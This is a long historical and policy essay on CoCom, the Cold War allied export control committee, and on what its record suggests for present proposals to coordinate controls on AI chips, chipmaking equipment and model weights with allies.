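# CoCom and Cold War Export Controls as a Precedent for AI Coalitions

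## What CoCom was and how it began

CoCom, short for the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal body in Paris through which the United States and its allies agreed which goods and technologies to keep from communist countries. It operated from 1950 until 31 March 1994 and had 17 members at its largest. It targeted the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies, as well as China, though the terms for China changed more than once. Members kept lists of the controlled items and promised not to export them to the targeted countries without permission.

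Arms were relatively easy to deal with, and most of the committee's work concerned dual-use goods, meaning goods or technology with both civilian and military uses. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, gives jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers as examples.

NATO's military plans became the justification for controlling civilian goods. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the allies thought it neither possible nor desirable to match the Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional weapons, so they relied on having better technology. That advantage would mean little if the other side could buy the same technology, and ordinary commercial suppliers sold much of it. The doctrine dates from the early 1950s, slightly after the first control lists, so it better explains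 why the controls lasted than why they began.

### From an American embargo to a shared one

The United States began restricting exports to the Soviet bloc on its own. On 17 December 1947 the National Security Council decided to stop shipments to the bloc of any goods that were in critically short supply at home or likely to add to Soviet military strength. On 1 March 1948 the Commerce Department began licensing exports to Europe. These dates come from the department's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a draft staff study that stayed secret for decades.

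American export controls had limited effect while a Soviet buyer could order the same goods in Birmingham or Milan. On 26 March 1948 the US Cabinet told officials to seek matching controls from Western Europe and Canada. The law establishing the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery, also called for such controls in a limited form. That August the agency running the programme and the State Department told the agency's representative in Europe to open discussions, and for some months the Americans negotiated with each government separately.

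The British and French then took the lead. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a study for Congress, found that American policymakers thought a British and French initiative more likely to succeed than one of their own. Siegbert (1949), the deputy head of the American aid mission in London, reported in the *London Embassy Files* that the French, at British suggestion, held an informal meeting in Paris on 17 January 1949 with Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland. They left the Americans out, partly because they expected the other countries to speak less freely with Americans present.

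The delegates were discussing an American list of 161 items, known as 1A. The British had put 101 of them on their own list and were still studying some of the rest. They urged the other governments to treat the matter as one of common security. Some governments, including France, were ready to agree on their own versions with the Americans. Others would use the American list as guidance but make no specific commitments. The rest avoided taking a firm position. The Italian delegate, whose government had already told the Americans that it would cooperate, was "almost inaudible" by the British account and talked only about Italy's recent trade agreement with the Soviet Union.

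This led to an Anglo-French list, much less comprehensive than the American ones. By mid-1949 officials had accepted that they needed a common forum. After informal meetings in Paris that October, the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium formed a Consultative Group. After inviting Denmark and Norway as observers, they decided in November to make it permanent.

OTA, the congressional agency, says the framework was completed that month and CoCom began operating on 1 January 1950. The political scientist Mastanduno also says it was functioning from January. Commerce Department staff put the start a little later. By their account, the Consultative Group agreed in January to set up CoCom as its working committee, CoCom first met in February, and the Group approved its lists and principles in May. There is no founding document to settle the question, so either date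 is acceptable.

Alarming events in 1948 and 1949 contributed to CoCom's founding. OTA names the Berlin crisis, Tito's break with Stalin, the proclamation of the People's Republic of China and the first Soviet atomic bomb. But the Paris meeting took place months before the bomb test in August 1949 and the Chinese proclamation in October, so those two events may have sped up the founding but could not have prompted it.

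Accounts differ on why the allies joined. OTA attributes it to the economic leverage that aid gave the United States. The Commerce Department staff, who were describing their own government's work, acknowledged that aid had helped but gave more weight to shared security aims and firm American persuasion. Siegbert's cable is consistent with both views, because the Americans had been pressing the British to act, and the British were making the case to others as their own.

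Governments also had a commercial reason to coordinate, since one that forbade a sale wanted to be sure that another would not quietly take the order. CoCom kept each member informed of what the others would embargo, which, as Casey explains, made it easier to judge whether giving up a sale was worthwhile.

### The members

The committee started with seven member countries. By 1953 it had 15, and that number did not change for more than thirty years.

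| Joined | Members |
|---|---|
| January 1950 | Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Early 1950 | Canada, Denmark, Norway, West Germany |
| 1952 | Portugal |
| 1953 | Greece, Japan, Turkey |
| 1985 | Spain |
| 1989 | Australia |

The early dates come from OTA and are less certain than they look in a table. Casey counts Denmark and Norway among the countries that had agreed on lists by January 1950. Japan's date is harder to settle, because Commerce Department staff named it as one of the five original standing members of ChinCom, the separate committee on trade with China, which first met in November 1952.

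Japan's entry also raised the question of whether CoCom should remain an Atlantic body. American officials first proposed a separate Consultative Group for the Far East, with the existing one renamed as European. The British wanted Japan in the existing structure and, according to the State Department, reported that France and Canada agreed. One office in the State Department objected that NATO and CoCom were growing together into "a sort of European club". A colleague thought this objection was unjustified because Japan was the only real industrial supplier to China in the Far East, and its main competitors for that trade were already members. Japan joined the existing structure, and CoCom was never purely Atlantic afterwards.

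By 1991, CoCom's members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1991). Sweden and Switzerland both sent delegates to the Paris meeting of January 1949, but they never joined and instead cooperated informally.

### A committee without a treaty

CoCom had almost no legal basis. It rested on neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, the kind of pact a US president can conclude without the Senate. OTA doubted that the members had ever written down their understanding, and thought they most likely had a gentlemen's agreement to follow the licensing rules that all had approved. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, an unclassified note from the early 1980s, likewise described a body with no charter and no standing under international law.

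A CoCom decision therefore had legal force only where a member government put it into national law. The committee could not enforce its decisions. Exporters reported to their own governments, and those governments chose what to bring to the committee in Paris. The CIA thought this reliance on self-reporting was perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom's effectiveness, because an unscrupulous firm or, more rarely, an uncooperative government could choose not to report a sale.

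In the original design, ministers or their representatives would set policy in the Consultative Group, and CoCom would carry it out. OTA says the Group soon stopped operating, but it may have lasted a little longer than that suggests, because the Commerce Department staff mention a Group meeting in July 1954 at which Denmark complained about American commercial policy. By the 1970s, everything ran through CoCom, where mid-level diplomats and technical specialists met in continuous session and decided by unanimity.

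In 1955 the United States kept a full delegation in Paris, made most of the control proposals and supplied a considerable part of the technical and intelligence support. Most of the other governments had no comparable permanent delegation and took part mainly when a matter affected their own interests. Commerce Department staff worried that this apathy could start a slow decline.

Although CoCom was informal, by 1955 its members were running an import certificate scheme, in which the importing country vouched that a listed item would arrive and come under its own export controls. A second certificate covered transit. Goods on the embargo lists could not cross a member's territory on the way to the Soviet bloc unless the original exporting country had authorised it.

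The United States also imposed its own re-export controls, which required foreign holders of US-origin goods to get American permission before reselling them. In OTA's example, a French firm that had obtained an item under an American licence had to apply to Washington for a new licence before reselling it, as if it were an American firm. In 1991 the National Academies noted that no other CoCom member required such authorisation for goods leaving another member or a cooperating country.

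### Why the members kept it quiet

The governments wanted discretion from their first meeting, in January 1949. Siegbert reported that they worried the Eastern bloc would take the controls for a declaration of economic warfare. The British Foreign Office insisted that the published order contain no hint of discrimination, so the British planned to require licences for every destination and to issue open licences for friendly ones at the same time or shortly afterwards. They also feared that publishing first would put them at a disadvantage in trade talks with Eastern countries. In March, Harold Wilson, then the minister for trade, told Parliament that more goods would come under control "in the interests of national security". Hansard (1949) also records that he declined to list the discussions with the Americans.

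This secrecy hid less from the other side than from the public at home. The Poles knew about the British list and practically asked for a copy during trade negotiations.

The French gave the frankest account of their reasons for secrecy. The Truman Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1951) records a meeting on 12 May between the French ambassador, Henri Bonnet, and the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson. The American government was considering disclosing CoCom and its lists because a proposed amendment threatened aid to countries that traded with the East, and officials wanted hard evidence of allied cooperation to counter it. Bonnet objected that France was in an election period, that nobody had ever told the French people about the trade controls, and that the news might disturb both the vote and talks among the four powers. He asked whether a general statement might do. An American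 official replied that the operation was no longer secret in fact, but Bonnet felt certain that it was not known in France.

Several of the other governments approached in 1949 doubted that the embargo was lawful, and OTA reported a suggestion that publicity might force some members to leave, either through domestic pressure or because the controls conflicted with their own laws. Secrecy also let members deny everything if the Soviet Union threatened to retaliate. Even in 1979, European officials described Italy as reluctant to admit its membership, although CoCom's president was Italian. OTA suspected that this reluctance was connected to the Italian Communist Party, which had just won nearly a third of the vote.

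The United States disclosed CoCom's existence in 1953, after members of Congress had complained that the allies were not doing their part. CoCom's control lists remained unpublished, but a patient reader could roughly reconstruct the industrial list by taking the published American control list and removing the items marked as controlled by the United States alone.

West German officials interviewed for OTA's 1979 study agreed that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation. They expected other members, especially the French, to refuse to acknowledge it publicly. They also expected ratification to undermine the embargo, because governments would have to justify it in open parliamentary debate. American officials were wary of any major change for similar reasons.

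OTA called its interviews impressionistic, and nobody ever tested the prediction, but it fits how the French had behaved in 1951. By 1979 CoCom's existence had been public for 26 years, so keeping it informal was by then mainly a way to avoid ever holding a vote on it.

### What was on the lists

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions list covered all military items. The atomic energy list covered sources of fissionable material, nuclear reactors and their components. Members seldom argued about either. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, and most of the committee's activity concerned it.

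The industrial list had three grades. Commerce Department staff recorded roughly how many items were in each before and after a large revision in August 1954.

| Grade | What a member could do | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|
| List I: embargoed | Sell only with CoCom's permission for that sale | 260 | 170 |
| List II: limited by quantity | Sell up to a set value or number of units; ask permission for more | 90 | 20 |
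| List III: watched after sale | Sell, then monitor the end use and report both the sale and the use to CoCom | 100 | 60 |

List I caused the most trouble. Its ten groups ranged from metalworking machinery and electronic and precision instruments to petroleum and rubber products, so the embargo reached well into ordinary industry. The list's length changed with the politics of the day. Estimates reproduced by OTA, pieced together from national lists and private interviews, put it at 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952 during the Korean War, 118 in July 1958 and 149 in March 1976. The counts are crude, since one entry can cover a single instrument or a whole class of machines, but the changes are too large to be an accident of drafting.

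The numbers reflected a disagreement about what "strategic" meant. All the members agreed to control goods of direct military importance. The Americans also wanted to control goods that supported the Soviet bloc's industrial base, and so indirectly its armed forces, but most of the other members did not accept this. Commerce Department staff blamed this disagreement for "interminably long" negotiations over metal rolling mills and ships.

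Members proposed additions to and deletions from CoCom's lists, and others could answer with counterproposals. The committee had no method of its own for deciding what belonged on a list, and it worked through the proposals in periodic reviews, usually every three or four years. Before a review, teams from several U.S. agencies studied each item. They asked who else could make it, whether the other side could reverse-engineer it, and whether controlling it was technically feasible.

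In 1978 the members agreed on criteria to guide their national systems. The National Academies list three. An item was strategic if it was designed for and used in military systems, if it contained unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, or if the target countries had a shortage of it that they could not overcome within a reasonable time in the event of war. The munitions list was based on the first criterion, and the other two lists were based on the remaining criteria.

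Technology was harder to list than equipment. When the Americans tried in the 1970s to shift the focus of controls from finished products to design and manufacturing know-how, other members objected that their governments had no legal authority to control the sale of know-how. Most European officials told OTA that no all-purpose definition of technology would work in practice for export controls.

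### Why the comparison with AI arises

The present argument is about three kinds of goods. AI chips are advanced processors, such as those of the American company Nvidia, used to train and run AI models. Chipmaking equipment includes the lithography tools made by the Dutch company ASML. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. All three raise the old dual-use problem because they have both civilian and military uses.

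The United States cannot keep chipmaking equipment from China through its own rules alone, because Dutch and Japanese firms also make it. In 2023, when Casey wrote, the US government was working with other governments on a joint restriction. The existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is poorly suited to this purpose. It had more than 40 members by 2023, including Russia. It names no target countries, and no member can veto another's sale.

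Several policymakers and experts have therefore urged the United States to coordinate controls with smaller groups of like-minded states. CoCom was such a group. It was closed to outsiders, openly targeted particular countries, and operated for 44 years. Some of the proposals Casey describes would create a new regime modeled on it.

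## Four positions on what CoCom teaches about AI

People who argue about AI export controls fall into roughly four camps. One wants a new standing regime of technology-producing democracies. Another would use American law to make allies match American rules. A third, more sceptical camp would keep the list of controlled goods short and avoid a formal bloc. The last would rather sell to China and keep it dependent on American products. Not all of them argue from CoCom, but each relies on claims about allies, embargoes or rivals that CoCom's record can help check.

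### A standing regime of technology-producing democracies

In 2022, about three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein called for a new multilateral export control regime. Wolf had been the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, and Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), two political scientists at Dartmouth College, argue against the proposal in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, where they quote its nickname, "CoCom's daughter".

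Wolf and Weinstein thought the four existing regimes were inadequate. Russia belongs to three of them, including the Wassenaar Arrangement. These decide by consensus, so Russia can block any addition to their lists, as well as its own expulsion. The regimes also exist only to limit the spread of missiles, conventional arms, weapons of mass destruction and the goods needed to make them. They offer little basis for acting against Chinese dominance of a key industry or the use of commercial surveillance technology on dissidents.

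Most allied governments had written their export laws around the same lists, so a government that agreed with Washington about China might still have had no legal power to refuse a licence.

Within months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the allies had amended their laws to block exports to Russia and Belarus of goods that were not on any export control regime's list. Their officials were also sharing information and coordinating enforcement. Wolf and Weinstein took this as proof that allies could do what they had long said their laws prevented. They also expected this cooperation to fade unless governments wrote it into law and created an institution for it.

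They wanted a core group of "techno-democracies" from Europe and the Pacific, but left open which countries would belong. The group would control goods, software and technology. If an item was too common to restrict everywhere, the group would control its sale to particular users or for particular uses. It would take up the older weapons-related work that Russia could now obstruct. It would also address newer concerns: China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, Chinese and Russian policies of turning civilian technology to military use, human rights abuses, and the resilience of allied supply chains.

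Members would face fewer licensing barriers when trading with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls, which apply to companies and goods in other countries, would no longer cover their exports. In return, each member would need a law allowing it to target named countries, including China, and would have to pay for more licensing and enforcement staff. Wolf and Weinstein expected that trying to do everything at once would fail. They proposed starting with a joint statement of what the allies were already doing about Russia, then a charter, then common controls on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes.

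The proposal does not say how the group would vote. Members would identify the items together, but the proposal lists what to copy from CoCom's structure as a question for later study. This is a large gap because a group that needs unanimity would produce very different controls on chips from one that can outvote a reluctant exporter.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a narrower proposal a few weeks after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Its paper, *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, deals mainly with semiconductors. CSIS wanted the coalition to include Singapore, Israel and Taiwan because they have significant chip industries but do not belong to Wassenaar. Members would agree on which items to control, share information, notify one another before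 exports and coordinate customs checks. This proposal does not include a voting rule either.

CSIS's best evidence for a standing arrangement comes from the 1990s, when China launched Project 909 to develop its own chips. William Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, recalls that Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold China the equipment while American regulators were still discussing whether to license American firms to do so. Reinsch has also testified that governments find it hard to agree on controls beyond a few items such as fissile material and stealth technology. This makes the proposal harder to carry out, and CSIS would rely partly on coercion. It expects actively enforced limits on the use of American software and tools to give partners "compelling incentives" to cooperate.

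### American law as the means of alignment

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank, would rely on that legal power more openly. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control Strategy* (2026) starts from the premise that controls on AI chips have worked. FAI puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, even with smuggling. It sees the weakness in the controls on chipmaking machines. China cannot yet build the most advanced AI chips without machines it cannot make itself, but while American firms face restrictions on selling and servicing those machines, their Dutch and Japanese competitors can often keep doing both.

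Delay is part of the trouble. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls nine to eleven months after the American ones of October 2022. That was close to what Washington had hoped for, since CSIS reported at the time that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, expected an agreement within nine months. But Lind and Mastanduno, who disagree with FAI about most things, also report that Chinese firms used the gap to stockpile chips, lithography machines and chemicals.

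The remaining gaps come from differences in law, so waiting will not close them. American officials refuse exports to China by default, while Japan requires a licence for every destination and the Dutch review applications case by case. Japanese and Dutch firms can therefore still sell China some goods and services that American firms cannot. FAI is most concerned about deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type that can still make powerful chips, and about their maintenance. On this account, China still receives the equipment and an American company loses the order.

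FAI doubts that persuasion alone will fix this. Chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one, so neither government has much reason to hurry. FAI therefore supports the MATCH Act, an April 2026 bill that would give allies a deadline to adopt equivalent controls. If they missed it, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over some foreign-made goods because their makers used US technology or tools. FAI thinks the threat is more credible if Congress writes it into law, presumably because an administration can more easily postpone a threat it made itself.

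The bill had sponsors from both parties in both chambers. It was still pending in December 2026, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among forthcoming measures. In June 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's technological edge, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). His statement supports the bill's aim but does not settle whether coercing allies is the way to achieve it.

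The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made an early version of this argument in 1983. In a complaint quoted in Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, it said that Washington would not need to control the resale of American goods from allied countries if the allies did so effectively themselves. There is also recent evidence that pressure can work. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress", though they cite this as a warning about the alliance.

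How long the leverage would last is less certain. The rule applies so widely because almost every chip currently depends on some American tool or design software. Foreign manufacturers that want to escape the rule therefore have a reason to replace the American technology. CSIS was already worried about this in 2022, and quoted the head of ASML as saying that Chinese customers could see alternatives to some American equipment. FAI does not address the risk. The threat would help the United States most if allies gave in quickly and Washington never had to carry it out.

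### A short list and no formal bloc

Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom plausibly helped to preserve the West's technological lead, although they find its effect hard to separate from everything else that held the Soviet Union back. They do not oppose export controls as such, but they worry about how a control regime behaves over decades. Their three lessons from CoCom are that the lists of controlled goods grew, controlled goods got through anyway, and the allies quarrelled.

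In their account, narrow controls expand partly because a rival's civilian economy also supports its armed forces. The Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon in 1976, made the case for the American push to control know-how, and the Pentagon then listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. The report even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, because people who used them would be better prepared to exploit advanced technology.

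Crises had a similar effect. Soviet units entered Afghanistan in 1979 with trucks from a factory that used Western equipment. Officials had thought the equipment harmless, but it now caused a scandal in Washington. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct that had little to do with technology, such as the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress watched for laxity, and officials learned that it was safer to leave an item on the list.

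Lind and Mastanduno see the same pressures on chip controls. The Biden administration promised a high fence around a "small yard" of critical technologies. In October 2023 it extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries. In December 2024 it added to the controls 24 types of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that AI systems need. A former Biden administration official told them that keeping the yard small was a daily struggle against other agencies.

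The earlier record is more mixed than this suggests. By 1958 CoCom's industrial embargo list was less than half as long as it had been during the Korean War. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s with a narrow list, after Washington had generally deferred to its partners' wish for one. So the lists grew during crises but could shrink afterwards, and the allies' influence seems to have helped shrink them, which is a point in favour of a committee.

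They argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of what it wanted through smuggling, espionage and resale by third countries, but that its planned economy made poor use of it. Chinese firms have the same channels and some new ones, such as renting computing power from cloud companies, and are far better at using what they get. The coalition also allows some leakage itself. The Biden administration let the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send restricted technology to their factories in China, putting allied unity ahead of a tighter embargo.

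Some people worry most about the quarrels among CoCom's members, because CoCom had better conditions than any coalition could expect now. Its members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union and traded little with it. Even so, when the United States extended sanctions to European firms during a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions. Today's chip suppliers disagree about how dangerous China is, most of them depend on its market, and they fear Chinese retaliation.

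Lind and Mastanduno object to Wolf and Weinstein's formal regime because it would make governments choose, or appear to choose, between the United States and China. Many governments hesitated to take sides even in 1949, when the threat was graver and less trade was at stake, which is why CoCom was informal. Some, perhaps South Korea, might now decline to join, and the United States would then have to punish an ally or tolerate a gap in the controls. Lind and Mastanduno also expect that a formal body would make it more tempting to use controls for wider political purposes. They point out that Wolf and Weinstein already want theirs to cover human rights and supply chains, where agreement is harder than on goods with a direct military use.

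The reply is a strong argument against a broad mandate but a weaker one against having any institution at all. Lind and Mastanduno think three conditions made cooperation easier under CoCom. One was that members met regularly and decisions applied to all of them at once. They concede that a new regime could restore this condition, but they still reject one because they think the harm from making governments choose publicly would be greater. CoCom's history is relevant to that judgement about today's governments but can't settle it.

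### Selling to China to keep it dependent

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, draws a different conclusion from China's ability to adapt. He argues that Chinese companies will build on American technology and remain dependent on it as long as they can buy American chips. Cutting them off would, in his view, give Chinese manufacturers a protected home market and the money and motive to catch up. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, describes Huang as the leading figure on this side of the American debate.

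Huang has made much the same case for years. On an earnings call in 2025, he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". In written remarks to House members on 1 December 2026, he argued that banning all chip sales would push China to build its own industry, and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". ABC News, which reported both statements, also noted that Huang accepted some limits on sales for national security.

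Two days later, in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) gave the principles behind the position without repeating the warning about Chinese self-reliance. He wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. Together these principles amount to selling China chips that are not the most advanced, which is roughly what the Trump administration did when it approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not the company's best.

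Huang, who has estimated the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, has an obvious interest in the answer. The argument also weakened politically in November 2026, when he resigned over a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. He returned within eleven days. Neither his interest nor his resignation shows that the argument is wrong, and people who don't sell chips make it too. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that controls drive Chinese firms to local suppliers and cannot work without covering more and more of the digital economy. This is close to Lind and Mastanduno's point about growing lists.

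Some Cold War evidence fits the idea that selling technology keeps the buyer dependent. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson's finding that Western equipment left the Soviet chemical industry relying on further imports instead of making it self-sufficient. But Soviet plant managers had little incentive to learn from what they bought, while Chinese firms have used foreign technology to become leading producers of solar panels and batteries. Similar sales to China might therefore teach its firms to make the technology themselves.

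Another difficulty is that Beijing may not want to stay dependent on American chips on any terms. Mueller cites a $47 billion state chip fund, launched in 2024, and official discouragement of purchases from Nvidia as signs that the controls are failing. But they also suggest that China would pursue self-reliance even if American chips were on sale. Project 909 is further evidence of this, since it began in the 1990s, long before the present controls.

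Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to everything available to Chinese firms in 2030 under two policies. If Washington made deals with China and let Chinese firms rent American computing power through American cloud companies, the ratio would be five to one with slow growth in Chinese chip production and three to one with fast growth. With strict, well-enforced controls, it would be seventeen to one and five to one.

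Huang claims that controls cause Chinese chipmaking to grow faster, so the relevant comparison is between slow Chinese growth with sales and fast Chinese growth under strict controls. Rhodium estimates a five-to-one American lead in 2030 in both cases. Even if Huang is entirely right about cause and effect, then, selling would leave the lead about where denial would. Selling might still look better after 2030, when a China that had built a large chip industry under controls could keep closing the gap.

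Rhodium thinks much of the disagreement is about timing. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and many supporters of tight controls expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors. They believe this could soon give the leader a decisive advantage. If so, delaying China by a few years is worth a great deal, even if China ends up self-sufficient. Huang regards the same development as another step in ordinary progress. On that view, the contest will last for decades, and who supplies the world's chips at the end matters more than a delay of a few years.

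### Tracking the goods and sharing the enforcement

Galeev and Sastry fit none of the four camps neatly. Galeev is a doctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and Sastry is an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They say that "for all intents and purposes" CoCom worked, a more generous verdict than Lind and Mastanduno's. But they go on to describe many enforcement failures, and by the end of the essay they call its results mixed. The two statements are compatible if "worked" means the embargo made Soviet computing slower and more expensive, but Galeev and Sastry do not define a measure of success.

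Their more useful point is that CoCom often failed because nobody could follow a controlled machine once it had left the factory. Buyers named false end users, routed goods through third countries or diverted them after delivery. Only the United States controlled re-exports, so a machine was much easier to send elsewhere once it had reached another member country. Galeev and Sastry conclude that an embargo needs several governments enforcing it and a reliable way to find the goods. They support a registry of AI chips, an idea they take from Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird, who noted that American export officials do not know where exported chips are.

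Recent events support this. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Nvidia has developed software to help detect smuggling, and Huang told the Senate that no company could stop it alone. A registry would be useful to almost everyone in this debate, including people who want to sell China older chips while withholding the newest. It would do less about Chinese firms that rent chips in foreign data centres, since those chips may be where their owners say they are. Galeev and Sastry therefore also want checks on data centres and cloud services.

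Galeev and Sastry are cautious about applying the rest of the Cold War record to AI. CoCom already existed when transistors reached telecommunications in the 1950s, whereas the United States now has to build a coalition in the middle of the race. China can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, and it recruits engineers from companies such as ASML and TSMC in a way the Soviet Union never could. They also observe that Chinese policy discussions tend to refer back to ChinCom, the stricter embargo that followed China's entry into the Korean War. Chinese readers may therefore remember Cold War export controls as a punishment, rather than as part of a long technological contest with Moscow, as Americans do.

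### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how much friction with allies to accept for a longer lead over China. But the camps also make factual claims that can be tested against the Cold War record.

Wolf and Weinstein's argument depends on the claim that consent held the allies together. CoCom lasted 44 years without a treaty, which looks like good evidence for that claim, but the lesson for AI depends on what the members were consenting to. If they stayed because they could usually get permission for the sales they cared about, a new regime on the same terms might also last for decades while letting a good deal of chipmaking equipment through.

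FAI's case depends on whether American pressure changed what allies did, and what drawbacks that pressure had. Accounts of CoCom's founding differ on how much American aid influenced it. Later pressure appears to have failed outright in the pipeline dispute but to have won the Dutch concession. The useful comparison is between kinds of pressure, because withholding aid, restricting a company's access to the American market, and claiming authority over goods made abroad may not work equally well.

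The camps also disagree about whether denial slows the target. FAI says that chip controls have kept China well behind in computing power, while Huang, like Lind and Mastanduno, thinks they may speed up Chinese innovation. In the Soviet case, it is hard to separate the embargo's effects from those of a planned economy's failings. If central planning caused most of the damage, CoCom deserves less credit and its success is a poor guide to China. In China, denial could slow AI development for some years and speed up the domestic chip industry at the same time. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, reported signs of both that November, with Tencent and Alibaba warning of delays and the government pushing harder for self-reliance.

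FAI agrees with Lind and Mastanduno that American firms lose business when the United States enforces controls more strictly than its allies do. FAI would solve this by having the allies enforce controls just as strictly. Huang counts the loss of the Chinese market itself as the cost, and stricter allied enforcement would not bring that market back. So it matters whether Western companies under CoCom mostly lost sales to one another or lost them altogether.

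Each plan for a coalition also has to deal with countries outside it. CSIS's plan would admit Singapore, Israel and Taiwan as members. FAI's method would reach foreign producers whether or not their governments agreed. CoCom had this problem with Sweden and Switzerland, which made advanced goods but never joined. The terms on which they cooperated are the nearest precedent for a country that wants access to American technology without joining a bloc.

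The last dispute is over whether the two cases are similar enough for CoCom's lessons to apply to AI. China trades with everyone in the proposed coalitions, can retaliate, and makes good use of the technology it obtains. The goods have also changed since CoCom's officials were mostly trying to stop machines from crossing a border. Lind and Mastanduno cite an estimate that smugglers can usually fit AI chips in a shoebox. A Chinese company can also rent computing power without importing anything, and model weights are a file that someone can copy.

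## How unanimity and exceptions worked

Wolf and Weinstein expect allies to stick to controls they have agreed on, and CoCom is the longest trial of that idea. Any member could veto another's sale of a listed item, but the committee could not punish a government that went ahead. The best evidence of how far this system bound its members is exception requests, in which a member asked CoCom to allow a particular sale of a listed item.

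### One request from start to finish

In 1977 a CoCom member asked to sell the Soviet Union a $3 million vacuum arc furnace, a machine for remelting metal into purer alloys. A presidential report printed in the House Committee on International Relations' *Export Administration Act* (1978) includes the case but does not name the exporter or its country.

An exporter first applied to its own government. Officials there decided whether the goods matched a technical description on the embargo list and, if so, whether to support the sale. The government submitted the case to CoCom only if its officials supported the sale.

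The other governments then reviewed the request. In Washington, the State Department passed it to the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments. Their specialists looked at what the equipment could do, who would use it and for what, and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. Disagreements went up from office directors to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. According to *Export Controls* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the State Department could not give CoCom a recommendation until the agencies agreed, so approval in effect required unanimity among the US agencies as well as among CoCom's members.

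Delegates met in Paris once a week to consider the requests. The rules called for a decision within 18 days of submission. If a member was not ready, the case moved automatically to a meeting two weeks later, after which the submitting government could allow further one-week extensions. Delegates mainly had to judge whether there was more than a minimal risk that the buyer would divert the goods to a significant military use.

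Unanimity meant only that no member objected, as the National Academies explained in 1991. A government with no opinion could stay silent, but a single objection blocked a sale. For example, the United States objected to the sale of a furnace because the Soviet Union might have used it to make special alloys for strategic purposes.

Members could also approve a sale with conditions, such as visits to check that a machine was still where the buyer had said it would be. In one case the buyer's side did not permit the visit, and the United States told the exporting government that it would not approve a similar request again. Members approved other requests after the exporter changed the equipment to meet objections.

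### How often CoCom refused

OTA's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives the outcome of every case over four years. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| Year | Cases | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Refused, share of all cases | Refused, share of cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
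| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 2.9% | 3.6% |

These averages include American requests, none of which CoCom refused in those four years. Without them, CoCom refused 7.4 percent of the cases it decided in 1976 and 6.1 percent in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977, so in practice it was mainly the United States that used the veto.

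Refusals also look more common by value. In 1977 CoCom approved sales worth $214 million and refused $19 million, about 8 percent of the total value it ruled on. In 1976 governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved. One or two very large deals could account for that, and according to the president's report, such deals often skewed the figures. Even so, a count of formal refusals misses large sales that governments gave up before a vote.

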